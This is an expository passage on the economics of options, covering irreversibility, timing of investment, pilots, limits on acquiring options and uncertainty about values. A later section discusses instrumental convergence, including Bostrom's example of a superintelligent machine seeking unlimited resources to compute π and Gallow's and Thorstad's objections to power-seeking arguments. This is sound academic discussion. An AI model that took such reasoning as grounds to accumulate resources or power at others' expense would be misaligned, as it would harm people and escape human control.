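Better information makes savings more useful. This is a reason to save more, since each pound does more good, but also a reason to save less, since a smaller sum is enough. The second reason is stronger when relative risk aversion is above 1. The saver in the bottom row still has a preference for flexibility, because she prefers more savings to less if they cost her nothing, but she gives up less present spending for it when she expects to learn.

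If the choice is all or nothing, it depends on the total value of keeping the option, which information can't reduce. But if the choice is how much to keep, it depends on the value of the last unit, which information can reduce. For the saver in the bottom row, finding out makes an extra pound of savings worth about 7 per cent less.

A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that better information favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised. It does so if information is worth more to a more flexible agent. The town meets this condition, because information is worth 4 to it if it hasn't built and nothing if it has. The cautious saver doesn't, because the more she has saved, the less she suffers from investing it badly. The paper also finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to let their spending vary between periods. In Epstein's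 saving model, highly risk-averse people also have this reluctance.

### When past choices also do harm

Gollier and colleagues consider a product that may turn out to be toxic, such as a fuel that warms the climate. People use some of it now, learn more about the danger and then decide how much to use later. The harm depends on the total they have used, minus whatever has decayed in the meantime. Using the product now therefore removes options, as developing the land did in the earlier example, but it also adds directly to the harm that people may suffer later.

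As in the saving example, learning has two opposing effects on current use. It makes people better off in future, because they can use more of the product if it proves safe and less if it doesn't. Expecting this, they worry less and use more now. But their future use will also vary more, because it will depend on what they learn, and people who save against uncertainty will therefore use less now.

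The second effect depends on *prudence*, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person save. If v is the utility of future consumption, and primes mark its successive derivatives, then

risk aversion A = −v″/v′ and prudence P = −v‴/v″

Gollier and colleagues show that better information reduces early use only if prudence, P, is at least twice risk aversion, A. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x at consumption x, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. Epstein's saving model has the same threshold.

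This condition is enough for a standard family of utility functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion. It is also enough when risks are small or the harm can take only two values. Gollier and colleagues prove that, for any utility function outside that family, better information leads to less early use in some situations and more in others.

Whether people satisfy the condition is unclear. When Gollier and colleagues wrote, estimates of relative risk aversion ranged from 0.1 to 100, and they note that it would have to be around 30 to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. If it is that high, the prospect of scientific progress would be a reason to use more of a suspect product now, as long as its effects could be undone.

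Gollier and colleagues then assume that people can stop using the product but can't remove what has already built up. This irreversibility gives people a further reason to use less early on. In a numerical example, the product is equally likely to be more harmful or less harmful, and a scientific report will change those odds to 70:30 one way or the other. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of the report cuts early use from 10 to 4 if people can remove the buildup, and to less than 2 if they can't. With γ at 1, a report this informative reduces early use only if they can't remove it.

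When γ is 2, the two effects oppose each other. If people cannot remove the product, making a weak report slightly more informative reduces early use, but making a strong one more informative increases it. Gollier and colleagues also cite Ulph and Ulph (1997), who found that irreversibility can even justify higher present emissions in a textbook model of global warming. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore doesn't automatically apply to pollutants that accumulate, although these are among the cases where people most often cite it.

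### When both choices are irreversible

Preventing lasting damage can also be irreversible, because the money spent on it may be impossible to recover. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) gives the example of a coal-burning power company that has to install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from its smoke. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, the company can't get its money back. Pindyck points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility. Ignoring lasting damage makes prevention look worse than it is, while ignoring unrecoverable costs makes it look better.

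Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs the risk of permanent damage against the risk of spending money that can't be recovered. A country that expects to learn more about climate change might emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but it might also invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. According to Pindyck, Kolstad had already shown in an earlier model with permanent pollution that faster learning lowers present emissions if all the spending on prevention can be recovered. If some of it can't, faster learning can either raise or lower them.

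For example, dust from a factory settles in a valley and never goes away. It is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. If it is harmful, this year's dust will do 3 units of damage and the dust from later years will do 16. A filter that stops all further dust costs 10, whether the town buys it this year or next.

If the town will learn nothing, it should do without the filter, because that costs 9.5 on average and buying one now costs 10.

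Now suppose the town will find out next year whether the dust is harmful. If it waits to buy a filter, it will pay nothing if the dust is harmless and 13 if the dust is harmful (3 in damage and 10 for the filter), an average of 6.5. Buying a filter now still costs 10 if it can't be resold. Expecting to learn more therefore increases the advantage of waiting from 0.5 to 3.5, which strengthens the case for polluting this year.

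But if the town could resell the filter next year for 8, learning would have the opposite effect. Buying now would cost 10 if the dust proved harmful and 2 if it proved harmless, because the town would then sell the filter. The average is 6, so the town should buy now. Reselling doesn't help a town that will learn nothing, because selling the filter would expose the town to later damage averaging 8.

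The dust is equally permanent in both cases, and only the resale value of the filter has changed. If the filter has no resale value, buying it permanently uses up money and waiting permanently pollutes the valley, so the town can't decide by the rule "avoid the irreversible". It has to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. If it buys a filter that it turns out not to need, it loses whatever it can't recover by reselling. If it waits and the dust is harmful, it loses 3. Since the two mistakes are equally likely, the town should buy now if the loss on resale would be less than 3. If they weren't equally likely, it would have to weight each loss by its probability.

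Economists disagree about whether irreversible emissions or irreversible spending on prevention matters more in climate policy. Gollier and colleagues doubted that the inability to remove greenhouse gases would matter much in itself, because it constrains people only if they would want to remove more than they emit. Saphores and Carr find in their model that neither irreversibility clearly prevails when uncertainty is small, but that people should cut emissions at once when uncertainty is large enough. People can also choose a form of prevention that is easier to abandon. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which models the climate and the economy together, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

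### Keep now, acquire later

Acquiring an option usually involves spending that the agent can't fully recover, as in the filter example. If the agent expects to learn more, this tends to favour keeping existing options now and acquiring new ones later.

Suppose the town has already built on its land and could clear it for 3. It would then have the same choice next year as if it had never built. If this year is its only chance to clear the land, it should do so, because the choice is worth 14. After paying 3 it would have 11, which is more than the 10 it would get by leaving the buildings alone. The quasi-option value is therefore as much a reason to regain the option as to keep it.

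But if the town can also clear the land next year for 3, it should wait. It will then clear the land only if wild land is worth 18, which gives it an average of 12.5. A town whose land is still wild can't postpone preservation in the same way, because once it builds, it loses the free choice between building and keeping the land wild. Epstein finds that waiting has a similar advantage for a producer who can order equipment now or at a higher price later. The more she will learn in the meantime, the less she should order now.

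This difference disappears when acquiring an option takes time. If clearing the land takes a year, the town has to start before it knows the answer, and it should start now, since 11 is still more than 10. The same is true of someone who needs five years to train as a surgeon and won't know for five years whether she wants to be one, because waiting to find out would also close off an option.

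## When do the costs of acquiring options outweigh their value?

Larger menus are worth more to an agent with a preference for flexibility, but the agent has to get them somehow. Courses charge fees and take years, and students sometimes fail them. An agent should acquire an option now only if

p·G − (1 − p)·L − c − d > W

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is the rise in the menu's expected value if it does, minus the value of any options the agent has to give up. L is the value the agent loses if the attempt fails, c is the price, and d is the cost of any delay. W is the expected value of the agent's best alternative to acting now. W is zero if the agent can only take the offer or leave it, but it may exceed the whole left side if the agent can decide later.

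### Adding a fourth prize

The agent in the example with prizes holds A, B and C, a menu worth 0.75. A fourth prize of the same kind, D, would raise that to 0.80. If D is certain to arrive, has no cost beyond its price and is on offer only now, the agent should be willing to pay up to 0.05 for it.

Suppose instead that D is free but getting it postpones the final choice by a year, and that the agent values a prize next year at 90 per cent of the same prize today. The larger menu is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, less than the 0.75 the agent gets by choosing now, so the agent should turn D down even though it is free. Waiting a year for D makes sense only if the delay reduces a prize's value by less than 6.25 per cent.

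The agent may also have to give up options to acquire new ones. Swapping C for D gains nothing, but giving up C for both D and a fifth prize, E, leaves four prizes and gains 0.05. Giving up both B and C for D leaves two prizes and loses 0.083.

Attempts can also fail. If the agent pays 0.02 whether or not D arrives, it needs a success rate above 40 per cent. Now suppose that the attempt is free, but the agent gains one prize if it succeeds and loses one if it fails. Success adds 1/20 and failure takes away 1/12, so the agent should try only if

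p/20 > (1 − p)/12, which means p > 5/8

An agent therefore needs a better than even chance. The required chance for an agent with n prizes is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which falls from 3/4 with one prize to about 0.55 with ten.

Finally, the agent may be able to put off buying D until it has learned how much it likes all four prizes. Suppose D costs 0.04. Buying in advance has an expected gain of 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. If the agent waits, it will buy D only when D beats the best of the others by more than 0.04. That happens about 21 per cent of the time, and the expected gain from waiting is (1 − 0.04)⁵/20, or about 0.041. Waiting can be worthwhile even when D is far too expensive to buy in advance. At a price of 0.2, buying in advance would lose 0.15 on average, while waiting would gain about 0.016.

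Several small costs can together outweigh a gain larger than any of them. Suppose an attempt to get D has an 80 per cent chance of success, costs 0.01 and loses a prize if it fails. If the expected gain is 0.04 and the expected loss from failure is 0.017, the attempt is worth 0.04 − 0.017 − 0.01, or about 0.013. A delay that costs another 0.02 would reduce this to about −0.007, so the agent should not make the attempt.

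### How many options are enough?

An agent with n prizes has a menu worth n/(n + 1) out of a possible 1, so new prizes can add at most 1/(n + 1). With three prizes, that limit is 0.25, so the agent should refuse even an unlimited supply of new prizes at a cost of 0.3.

If the agent can buy prizes one at a time, it should continue until the next one adds less than it costs. Going from n prizes to n + 1 adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). At a price of 0.01 each, the ninth prize is worth buying because it adds 0.0111, but the tenth adds only 0.0091, so the agent should stop at nine.

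| Price of each extra prize | Number of prizes at which the agent stops | Value of the final menu | Total paid, starting from three | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 0.969 | 0.028 | 0.191 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.990 | 0.0096 | 0.230 |

The cost per prize has to fall about a hundredfold before the agent wants about ten times as many prizes. Lower costs lead to more acquisition, but most of the benefit comes from the first prizes. An agent that pays 0.0001 per prize ends up with ninety more prizes than one that pays 0.01, but its menu is worth only 0.09 more.

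### Buying now or buying later

Acquiring an option is often an irreversible investment, as the town's filter was when it had no resale value. Suppose a workshop costs 10 and next year will prove to be worth either 0 or 24, with equal chance. Buying it now yields 12 − 10 = 2 on average. An agent that waits will buy only if the workshop is worth 24, so it gains 14 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 7.

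The agent should wait, even though buying now is profitable, because buying today uses up its option to buy next year. If the offer expired today, waiting would yield nothing and the agent should buy.

Many real offers are somewhere in between. If there is only some chance that the offer will still stand next year, waiting is worth 7 times that chance, so the agent should buy now if the chance is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the offer is certain to stand but the price will rise, waiting is better as long as next year's price is below 20. If the asset would earn more than 5 during the year, the agent should buy now.

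Being able to resell the asset also favours buying now. If the agent can get a refund when the asset turns out to be worthless, buying now yields 2 plus half the refund. With a full refund of 10, it yields 7, the same as waiting.

Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, describe these possibilities in the language of finance, where a *call option* is a right to buy something and a *put option* is a right to sell it. A firm that could buy equipment now or later has a call option, and it would give that up by buying now, which makes it less willing to buy. If the firm could resell the equipment, buying would also give it a put option, which makes it more willing.

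Dixit and Pindyck argue that waiting to invest has value because the firm can still buy later. They argue that irreversibility, the usual explanation, matters because it removes the put option that would otherwise favor investing now. Both conditions matter in the workshop example, where the agent has no reason to wait if it can get a full refund or if the offer expires today.

Land, mineral reserves and licences that a government issues in limited numbers may be hard to buy later, which favours buying early. Specialised equipment is usually hard to resell, which favours waiting. For example, a steel manufacturer wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when nobody else will pay much for one. Timing also matters to a person choosing between a course that runs every year and a scholarship that she can accept only this month. She can reasonably accept the scholarship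 while much less certain about it than she would need to be about the course.

### When value must be twice the cost

In the workshop example, a single piece of news settles the question. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, consider a project whose value keeps changing, so some uncertainty always remains. Their first example is a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Like the town with its wild land, the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin.

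To find the margin, suppose the project costs K and is now worth V, and the investor decides to buy when its value reaches some higher target C. This plan is worth

(C − K) · (V/C)^β

The first factor is the profit at the moment of purchase. The second reduces that profit to allow for the time it may take to reach C, and for the possibility that the project never gets there. A higher target means a larger profit that is further away. The investor does best with the target

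C = β/(β − 1) · K

The number β is the root greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

where r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility (the typical size of the yearly change in the project's value, as a proportion of that value), and δ is the payout rate. The payout rate is the yearly income, again as a proportion of value, that an owner receives and someone who waits does not. Dixit and Pindyck use the same factor, β/(β − 1), for a firm that can add capacity at any time at a constant cost but can never sell it.

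When the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent, the equation becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04. That gives β = 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

Suppose such a project costs 10 and is now worth 15. Buying it at once yields 5. Waiting until it is worth 20 yields (20 − 10) × (15/20)² ≈ 5.6, while waiting until it is worth 30 yields only 5 because the wait is too long. An investor who buys at 15 therefore makes a profit of 5 but gives up the option to wait, which is worth 5.6.

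The required value depends heavily on the circumstances, as variations on this case show.

| Change from the basic case | β | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Volatility of 10 per cent | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| Volatility of 40 per cent | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| Payout rate of 8 per cent | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| Purchase cost rises by 4 per cent a year | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 8 per cent chance each year that the opportunity vanishes | 3.00 | 1.50 |
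| 20 per cent chance each year that the opportunity vanishes | 4.00 | 1.33 |

The row for rising costs uses Dixit and Pindyck's extension of the formula, in which the multiple shrinks towards 1 as the cost rises faster, until the firm is in effect choosing between investing now and never investing. The last two rows use McDonald and Siegel's finding that a chance of losing the opportunity has the same effect as a higher interest rate, with the project's expected growth held constant. A firm might lose the opportunity if a rival launched a better product first.

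An opportunity to invest can also be valuable before the investor buys anything. In one of McDonald and Siegel's cases, where β is again 2, the opportunity to invest in a project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents per dollar of the project's cost if the investor can wait. Even if the project's value falls by an average of 5 per cent a year, the opportunity is worth 6.3 cents per dollar, because the value might still rise.

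These multiples apply only if the investor can wait indefinitely. On the last day of an opportunity with a known end date, the investor should buy if the value exceeds the cost by any amount.

Whether a decision can wait affects the choice between keeping options and acquiring them. Suppose a woman owns an asset worth 15 and will lose it for good tonight unless she pays 10. She should pay. Her neighbour can buy a similar asset for 10 at any time and, in the basic case, should wait until it is worth 20. Either of them could pay 10 now and have an asset worth 15, and they can choose differently without being loss-averse. If she could safely delay paying and his offer expired tonight, she should wait and he should buy. Preservation deserves priority in the original example because the threat is urgent, but some acquisitions are just as urgent.

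### Buying a little in order to learn

An agent can sometimes learn only by acting, like the town that built on a tenth of its plot. Pindyck separates two kinds of uncertainty about the cost of finishing a project, using nuclear power plants in the 1980s as his example. The first is about how much time, effort and material the plant will take, which a builder discovers only by building it. The second is about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not anyone builds.

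A project can be worth starting even when the expected cost of finishing it is more than it is worth. For example, a project might be worth 10 when finished and cost either 4 or 20, with equal chance. The average cost is 12, so committing to finish it would lose 2 on average. But if the first stage costs 2, counts towards the total and reveals what the total will be, the builder can abandon the project if the total is 20. If it is 4, she spends another 2 and receives 10. Starting is therefore worth −2 + ½ × 8 = 2.

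If the uncertainty is about the price of steel, which will settle by itself next year, she should wait. Waiting is worth 3 on average, because she will then build only if the total cost is 4. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the right choice depends on whether she has to act to learn the cost.

The workshop can illustrate how much to buy. Suppose nobody can discover what it is worth without owning part of it, and that an investor can buy a share s now and the rest next year at the same price. The share bought now yields 2s on average, and the chance to buy the remainder after learning yields 7(1 − s). The total is

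7 − 5s

Buying a tenth is worth 6.5, while buying everything is worth 2. The best purchase is the smallest one that reveals the answer. Even if the share were useful only as a test, it would be worth up to 5, the difference in value between buying with the answer and buying without it.

Early purchases can also build skill rather than provide information. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) models a firm that can install an artificial intelligence system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. The technology will improve by an uncertain amount. The system's yield is the firm's capability multiplied by the technology's quality, and a pilot raises that capability before the firm decides on full installation. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the added capability exceeds the pilot's cost.

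For example, suppose installation will cost 10 next year, the firm's capability is 1, and the technology will have a quality of 6 or 14 with equal chance. A firm that waits will install only if the quality is 14, for an average gain of 2. A pilot that raises capability to 1.5 increases the yield in the good case from 14 to 21 and the average gain to 5.5, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.5. If the quality will instead be 2 or 18, with the same average, the pilot is worth 4.5. Tewari shows that this kind of extra uncertainty never lowers the value of waiting or of piloting, and leaves the value of immediate installation unchanged.

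Uncertainty can be a reason to acquire something soon, as long as the purchase is small, teaches the buyer something, and leaves the larger decision open. The argument fails if the lessons don't apply to the larger decision, as when a firm wastes money on a pilot that teaches it nothing useful about the full system.

### The case for continuing to acquire

The agent with prizes stops at nine because the prizes are substitutes for each other, the price stays the same, and its utility has a ceiling. Without these assumptions, it might have reason to continue much longer.

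*Complementary resources* are more useful together than apart. Suppose a farmer needs land, seed and water. Each costs 3, and all three together are worth 12, but any one or two are worth nothing. If she judges each purchase by what it adds immediately, she buys nothing, even though buying all three would gain her 3. Once she has two, the third is worth 12, four times its price.

The farmer uses her resources together, like the two shoes in a pair, so her motive for acquiring the next resource can get stronger as she acquires more. The falling marginal value of options on a menu therefore doesn't apply here.

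When the effect continues without limit, the agent has *increasing returns*. Tewari's formula multiplies two inputs, so doubling both of them quadruples the yield. His firm can't buy unlimited amounts of either, but suppose an agent could buy as much of both as it wanted at 5 per unit. With x units of each, it would gain x² − 10x. It would lose 25 with five units of each, break even with ten, gain 200 with twenty and gain 1,200 with forty. Such an agent should buy either nothing or as much as it can get.

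Utility may also have no ceiling. Suppose the prizes still have an average utility of 0.5, but many have small values and a few have very large ones (an exponential distribution). The nth prize adds 0.5/n. If each prize costs 0.01, the agent should continue to the 49th prize instead of stopping at the ninth, and would be indifferent about the 50th. Each prize still adds less than the one before, but the total possible gain has no limit.

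An agent with certain goals would also never have enough resources. A superintelligent machine that wants only to calculate the digits of π, for example, could always calculate more of them with more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives this example and thinks the machine would, in many situations, have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources".

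Acquiring resources takes time that the agent could spend using them. Suppose an agent has eleven days to calculate as many digits as it can and starts with one computer. Each day it can either build one more computer or calculate with all the computers it has. If it calculates from the start, it gets eleven computer-days of work. If it builds for five days, it has six computers for the remaining six days and gets 36 computer-days. No other schedule gives more, so the agent stops building about halfway through, even though it would always prefer more digits.

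With increasing returns, the agent keeps acquiring for longer. If all the computers can help build others, so that their number doubles with each day of building, the agent should build for nine or ten of the eleven days. Either way, it gets 1,024 computer-days of work. This is probably the best case for expansion, because nearly all the agent's effort goes into acquisition even though acquisition is only a means.

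The conclusion still depends on the goal. An agent with only one day should build nothing, whether or not the computers multiply. Gallow makes a similar point about an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources it doesn't need for the trip would delay the milk.

### Valuable to have and rational to pursue

Arguments for expansion often begin with the claim that money, technology or influence would help with almost any goal. Gallow accepts that this is plausible for some of these things, but denies that an agent is therefore likely to pursue them.

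He writes that becoming a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail. A claim that wealth would be valuable to have concerns only G in the rule for acquisition, while whether an agent should pursue wealth also depends on all the other terms. For example, the fourth prize is valuable to have because it adds 0.05, but an agent that has to give up 0.2 in advance to get it shouldn't pursue it.

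Gallow thinks people miss this step when they say that an agent "will be incentivised" to gain something. They could mean that having the thing would help the agent, or that the agent has sufficient reason to pursue it. The first claim is easier to establish, but only the second helps predict what the agent will do.

If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without incurring costs, then power is valuable by definition, but acquiring it may still not be worth the cost. Gallow points out that cost-free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense, and this doesn't imply that intelligent machines will collect candles. If "power" means having more options, even having it isn't always valuable. More options take more effort to think about, and other people may resent someone who has more options than they do or start competing with her.

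Defenders of the case for expansion can reply that a highly capable agent would face much lower costs. In the prize example, cutting the cost from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the stopping point from nine prizes to 99. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling its costs low assumes something about its desires. That assumption is awkward for anyone who, like Bostrom, thinks an intelligent agent could have any desires at all.

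The answer is right about costs that come from disliking something. Someone who hates deception would find it costly to get money by fraud, however good she is at it. The answer is less convincing about the cost in time. An agent that can do in an hour what used to take a week has more time left for nearly any goal with a deadline, so some costs can fall without our assuming anything special about what the agent wants.

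But greater capability can also increase what an agent gives up to acquire options, because its time becomes more useful elsewhere. If the agent calculating π becomes twice as fast at calculating and no faster at building, it should still build for five days, since the benefit of each new computer and the calculation lost each day it builds have both doubled. If it becomes twice as fast only at building, it should again build for five days, but it ends up with eleven computers instead of six. It acquires more because it is better at acquiring, and general intelligence need not improve that skill more than others.

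In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) draws a distinction parallel to Gallow's. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

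The two examples involve different costs. Gallow's reluctance to pursue a fortune comes from the time it would take and the risk of failure, and a more capable person might face less of both. Thorstad's reluctance comes from his other values, so making the robbery easier would not weaken it. But those values would not restrain an agent that cared only about money. His example therefore shows that agents can have a reason to hold back, but not that every agent has one.

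Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit does not specify how much an agent will try to acquire. Most people want to be paid every month, few would seize great wealth by seriously harming others, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. He therefore says that a separate argument is needed to show that artificial agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He finds that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their results on keeping options open extend to accumulating resources at the expense of other agents.

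How much an agent acquires can depend entirely on how much weight it gives to the harm this does to others. Suppose each unit of a resource always brings the agent a benefit of 1, while taking the first unit does 0.01 of harm to others, the second does 0.02, and so on. If the agent counts that harm in full, it stops at about 100 units. If it gives the harm a tenth of that weight, it stops at about 1,000. If it gives the harm no weight, it has no reason to stop in this example.

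## Does it matter why the agent is unsure of its values?

In most of the calculations so far, the agent learns how much it likes each prize before it has to choose one. That assumption fits a diner who will know by Friday whether she wants steak. It fits less well someone who wonders whether eating steak is wrong, someone who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine, or someone who fears that wealth will make her selfish. All of these people are in some sense unsure of their values, but they don't have the same reasons to keep or acquire options.

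### Tastes that the agent will discover

Kreps's formula describes the diner because she will find out what she wants and is happy to let that guide her choice. The earlier results therefore apply unchanged. Keeping a third prize can be worth up to 0.083 to her, and gaining a fourth can be worth up to 0.05.

### Moral questions that may stay open

Some uncertainty about values may never be resolved. A person can think about the ethics of eating meat all her life without reaching an answer. If an agent will learn nothing before it chooses, a choice among three prizes is worth 0.5 to it, the same as a single prize, so it shouldn't give up anything to keep or acquire extra options.

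This result depends on the prizes looking alike in advance. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, discusses choosing the act with the highest *expected choice-worthiness*. The agent scores each act on every moral view it takes seriously, then averages the scores, weighting each by its credence in that view. Under this rule, a new option can be valuable even to an agent that will never learn which view is right.

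For example, suppose a donor gives equal credence to two moral views. One charity scores 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, and another scores the reverse. If she will never settle which view is right, having these two charities to choose from is worth 0.5 to her, and adding a third that scores 0.7 on both views raises this to 0.7. If she will settle it before she donates, the first two are already worth 1 and the third adds nothing. The prospect of settling the question therefore changes which options she should look for, from ones that do fairly well on every view to ones that are excellent on at least one.

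A chance of learning restores part of the value of the extra prizes. If the agent has a 40 per cent chance of learning all its utilities in time, and otherwise learns nothing, three prizes are worth 0.6. Losing one would lower that value by 0.033, and gaining a fourth would raise it by 0.02. Both figures are 40 per cent of what they would be if the agent were sure to learn, so the loss is still larger than the gain by the same proportion. But the price of a prize doesn't fall with the chance of learning, so at 0.01 per prize this agent should stop at five prizes instead of nine.

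The agent may do better to put its effort into reflection than into getting a fourth prize. If reflection raised its chance of learning what it values from 40 to 60 per cent, that would add 0.05 to the value of its three prizes, two and a half times what a fourth prize would add.

### Options that the agent cannot rank

An agent has *incomplete preferences* if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, recall the economist Amartya Sen's two readings of Buridan's ass, which stands between two haystacks and cannot choose. The ass is either indifferent between the haystacks or unable to rank them. Adding a handful of hay to one haystack would lead an indifferent ass to choose it, but an ass that can't rank them might still be unable to choose.

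Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, derive a preference for flexibility from incomplete preferences. They begin with an agent who can rank only some of her future options. Under standard assumptions, a set of utility functions represents this partial ranking, and she ranks x at least as high as y only when every function in the set gives x at least as much utility as y. By the time she chooses, she will have a complete ranking, which must agree with the partial one on every pair of options that the partial one ranks.

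Under the next axiom, *time consistency*, menu F is better than menu G if, for every item in G, F contains something at least as good according to all the functions, and if it also contains something strictly better than one of G's undominated items (the items she can't yet rule out choosing). It follows that adding an item never makes a menu worse. Apart from a technical exception, adding an item makes the menu strictly better exactly when the items already there don't dominate the new one. The agent will therefore agree to give up only options she already knows she won't need.

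The person choosing between music and medicine might score music 10 for meaning and 0 for security, and medicine the reverse, without knowing how much weight to give meaning and security. A teaching job that scored 4 on both would add nothing, even though neither career beats it on both, because tossing a coin between music and medicine gives an average of 5 on each. A teaching job that scored 6 on both would add something, because it would be the best choice whenever she gave meaning between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight.

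In *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, Koida (2018) makes this test an axiom. Adding an option improves a menu if and only if no item already on the menu, and no random mixture of those items, is at least as good as the new option by the agent's partial ranking. He proves that a single set of possible tastes then explains both why the agent can't rank some options and why she wants larger menus.

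Kraus and Sagi admit that their axiom can be too strong. Someone may know that she will be in the mood for either a Shakespeare play or a comic opera, and never be close to indifferent between them. Likewise, if the woman choosing a career will end up caring only about meaning or only about security, she will never take the teaching job, even if it scores 6 on both, yet the axiom still requires her to value having it as an option. Kraus and Sagi show that a narrower definition of the undominated items removes the problem.

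Kraus and Sagi also argue, in an early version of the theory, that investors with changing tastes are immune to manipulation only if they put a premium on flexibility. In the same version, they find that the range of tastes an agent might come to have never widens with time. If so, she can safely discard for good any option that she would reject today under every taste she might come to have.

None of this favours keeping options over acquiring them. The argument that losing an option does more harm than gaining one does good depends on the agent assigning probabilities to her possible tastes and averaging over them, which the theory doesn't require.

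### Preferring fewer options

The case for flexibility is weaker if the agent must choose while she is still undecided. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, 2009) models an agent who learns which option was better only after choosing. She ignores dominated options, but when several undominated ones remain, she fears picking the one that will turn out worst.

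Koida's example of sunscreen and an umbrella illustrates this. Sunscreen is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, the umbrella is worth the reverse, and sunshine and rain are equally likely. Either item alone is therefore worth 0.5. If the traveller has both and must pick one before seeing the weather, she fears she will make the worse choice whatever the weather, so the menu is worth 0 to her. She would pay up to 0.5 to have one item taken away.

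She would still welcome some new options. A large parasol that keeps off both sun and rain would be worth 1 in any weather. It would dominate the other two items, so she would no longer face a dilemma, and the menu would be worth 1.

Applying the same reasoning to the prizes gives the last column below. Before the agent learns its utilities, no prize dominates another, so each new prize gives it another way to choose badly.

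| Prizes on the menu | Will learn its utilities | Has a 40 per cent chance of learning | Won't learn | Won't learn, and fears choosing the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The fearful agent would pay as much to get rid of the third prize as the agent that expects to learn would pay to keep it.

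Both attitudes can be reasonable, depending on whether the indecision will pass. Sen calls incompleteness *tentative* if more information or thought might resolve it, and *assertive* if the options can't be ranked. Arlegi and colleagues build this distinction into a theory of menus. In their theory, having both x and y is better than having either alone if the two are tentatively unranked, but worse if they are assertively unranked. Their example of a painful choice comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner in Auschwitz has to decide which of her two children will live.

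*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* found that even slight indecision makes a cautious agent prefer flexibility in every case. Arlegi and colleagues say an important reason for this result is the assumption that the indecision will eventually pass. Without that assumption, the same person can want more options in some cases and fewer in others. If the woman choosing between music and medicine expects a year of trying both to settle the question, she should keep both open. If she thinks nothing could settle it, she may be relieved if the medical school rejects her.

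How much an agent minds being unable to rank some options may also depend on whether those options matter to her. Arlegi and colleagues imagine a vegetarian whose menu offers a vegetarian meal and chicken. Adding turkey doesn't bother her, although she can't rank it against chicken, because she won't eat either. But adding a second vegetarian meal that she can't compare with the first might bother her.

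### Values that the agent does not want to have

The person who fears becoming selfish can predict a change in her values, but she doesn't want her later values to decide what happens. *Parfit and the Russians* quotes a similar case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In the longer extract in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), he adds that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

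The Russian is giving something up to lose an option he would otherwise have later. Whether this is wise by his present values depends on why he might want to revoke the gift. Suppose he now values the gift at 10 and keeping the land at 0. There is a 30 per cent chance that his ideals will fade, and a separate 10 per cent chance that he will keep them but discover that the gift would ruin the peasants, which would make it worth −20.

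If he stays free to revoke, he will give the land away only 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 6. If his wife always refuses, the arrangement is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. So he should bind himself, though he should stay free if the chance of his ideals fading were below 20 per cent. The best arrangement, worth 9, is for his wife to refuse if his ideals have faded and consent if he has learned something. But she would find it hard to tell which had happened, because a man who has lost his socialist ideals will usually say that he has learned something.

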